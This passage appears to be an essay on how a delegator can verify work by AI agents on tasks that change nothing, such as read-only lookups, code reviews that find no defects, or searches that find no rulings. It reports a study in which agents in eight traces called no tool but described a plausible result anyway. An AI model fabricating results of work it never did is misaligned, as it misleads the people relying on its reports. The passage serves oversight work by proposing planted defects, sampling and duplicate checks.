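Inspecting the end state can't show whether an agent did a task that only reads data, because such a task changes nothing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) scores agents partly on the final state of the system, but this part of the score is empty for read-only tasks. In eight of its traces, the agent called no tool and described a plausible result anyway. The delegator can check a price by looking it up again, but to check work based on reading 40 files, the delegator would have to read them too.

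Inspecting the code cannot show whether a review that reported no defects took place, because the code is unchanged either way. The same problem arises with a search for earlier court rulings that reports none, or a night of monitoring without an alarm. Without a trustworthy transcript or receipts, the delegator has to rely on planted defects and a sample of the sub-agent's notes, or have some of the work done twice.

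The company can sometimes change the task so that it leaves something to inspect. It could ask the reviewer to write a new test for each file, then run those tests on a copy of the code with planted defects. A reviewer that hasn't opened a file will struggle to write a test that fails when someone breaks the code. But if the code is already wrong, the reviewer may assume the faulty behaviour is correct and write a test that requires it.
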